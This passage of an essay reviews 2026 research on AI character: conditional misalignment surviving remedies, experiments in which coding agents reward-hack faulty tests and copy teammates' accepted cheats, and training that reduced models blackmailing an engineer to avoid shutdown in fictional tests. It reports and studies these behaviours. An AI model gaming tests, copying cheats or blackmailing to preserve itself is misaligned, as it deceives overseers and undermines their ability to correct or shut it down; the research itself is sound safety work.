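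But a model that seems repaired can still misbehave. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing good data in with the bad, training on good behavior afterward, and "inoculation prompting", in which trainers ask for the bad behavior during training so that the model does not treat it as its normal conduct. All three could produce models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved as broadly as before when something in the conversation triggered it. The triggers were hard to predict.

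### Cheating that spreads between agents

People also do wrong because others around them do, which Herd gave as part of the reason ordinary people take part in atrocities. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) looked for a similar effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents run on six commercial models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

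Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

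Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. In one experiment, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came before the cheat was approved. Among warned agents, 20 percent cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record showed it as accepted.

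Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the next problem, every agent in the networks followed the rule. Cheating was more persistent within a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem, even though they could not see any teammate's work on it. Among agents that had not seen an accepted cheat, 32 percent did.

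Vaid compares this to research on social norms, which finds that people break rules more readily after seeing others break them with approval. Since the models learned from human writing and from human judgments of their answers, they may have picked up the same tendency. The experiments with labels fit this explanation, because they changed only the verdict on the code.

But the agents might have had a simpler reason to cheat than conformity. A teammate's cheat shows how to pass a test that looks impossible, and for agents working alone, it made no difference whether the cheat was attributed to an approved teammate or to no one. Another 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading only that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. A new employee given both that statement and a rule against gaming the tests might also wonder which one the boss meant. So some of the apparent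 conformity may be a wrong guess about what the people in charge want.

One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did not cheat at all and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another team's experiments an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's did, so this result is not a stable ranking of companies. But it does show that a model can learn from human writing without following a bad example in this situation.

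These results point to a risk in dividing power among many machines. People can correct one another partly because they differ. If thousands of agents are copies of one model, an opportunity that leads one of them to cheat will probably lead most of the others to cheat too.

### Whether training can produce better than human character

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this, mostly through experiments on two older models.

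They first generated thousands of similar temptations, kept the transcripts in which the model resisted, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misconduct, averaged over three kinds of test, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with more data.

A less direct method worked just as well with 1/28 as much text. In these examples the user, not the model, faces a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the model gives thoughtful advice. Claude wrote the answers and then revised them to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without the revision, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

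The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. In many of the stories, an AI has an ordinary difficult conversation, and a narrator describes how it sets boundaries or deals with self-criticism. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail, but together with the documents they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement remained after later reinforcement learning.

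This is the closest anyone has come to trying Bostrom's suggestion. Engineers described a character they thought better than the one their model had, and the model then showed some of that character in situations the training never mentioned. The result also supports Byrnes's hope that how a machine acquires a virtue affects how widely it applies that virtue, since examples with reasons had a greater effect than examples of good conduct alone.

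Some of the training did not carry over to other situations. Training models on temptations like those in the tests improved their test scores but not their results in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked "what do you think".

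Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues identified some training that generalizes well, while Lindsey described what usually happens. But a machine that ran the world would constantly meet situations unlike its training, so its training would have to generalize well every time.

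These experiments also don't show that Claude's character is better than a person's. They compare models with other models, and nobody gave the same dilemmas to people. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of AI benchmarks in which eight of the nine safety benchmarks also lacked human results. Most people would probably not blackmail a colleague to keep their jobs, so a blackmail rate of 1 percent might be better than the human rate or slightly worse.

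### Good character or faithfulness

Companies that can shape a model's character have to decide what character to aim for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their answers.

Anthropic puts more weight on the model's own values. Its constitution is about 20,000 words long and sets out an ethical framework as well as a character, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast discussion with the company's head of personality alignment (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Anthropic uses it when training Claude on examples and when rewarding Claude's behavior. This approach is fairly close to Bostrom's idea of aiming for exceptionally good character.

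OpenAI puts more weight on doing what people want. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how they should behave, and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only the instructions they thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everybody. The October 2026 version of the Model Spec lists five values, including care and honesty, but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the rest.

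OpenAI and Anthropic differ in emphasis. OpenAI sets limits that users can't override, and its earlier post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the ideal model to "a high-integrity human assistant", which describes character. Anthropic does not want Claude to act on its conscience regardless of what people say. One instruction that Kutasov and colleagues used to generate good examples told the model to argue loudly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. After the training on advice, a model that faced deletion in a test reasoned that the company's leaders had the right to delete it and that it should comply.

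Each emphasis has a familiar weakness. A faithful model might serve a tyrant, and one with strong values of its own might resist correction. Neither company wants a model that behaves like the average person in its training data.

### Conduct without unchecked power

None of these models has held unchecked power. Developers could retrain or switch off every one of them, and the worst most could do in a test was blackmail a fictional executive or cheat on a programming problem. Even the students in the Swiss experiment on power could take real money from other people.

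The tests may also fail to measure what a model would do if it believed the situation was real. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs tend to act in such stories. If so, the blackmail was partly role-play and not evidence of a settled wish to survive. But a system with real power could do just as much harm while playing a part, and good behavior in a test could also be role-play.

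Unchecked power would also remove much of the difference between the two companies' aims. A chain of command works only while instructions from people above the model can stop it. If a model could deceive or overrule all of them, it would keep obeying them only if it were still disposed to, so OpenAI would be relying on its model's character as much as Anthropic relies on Claude's.
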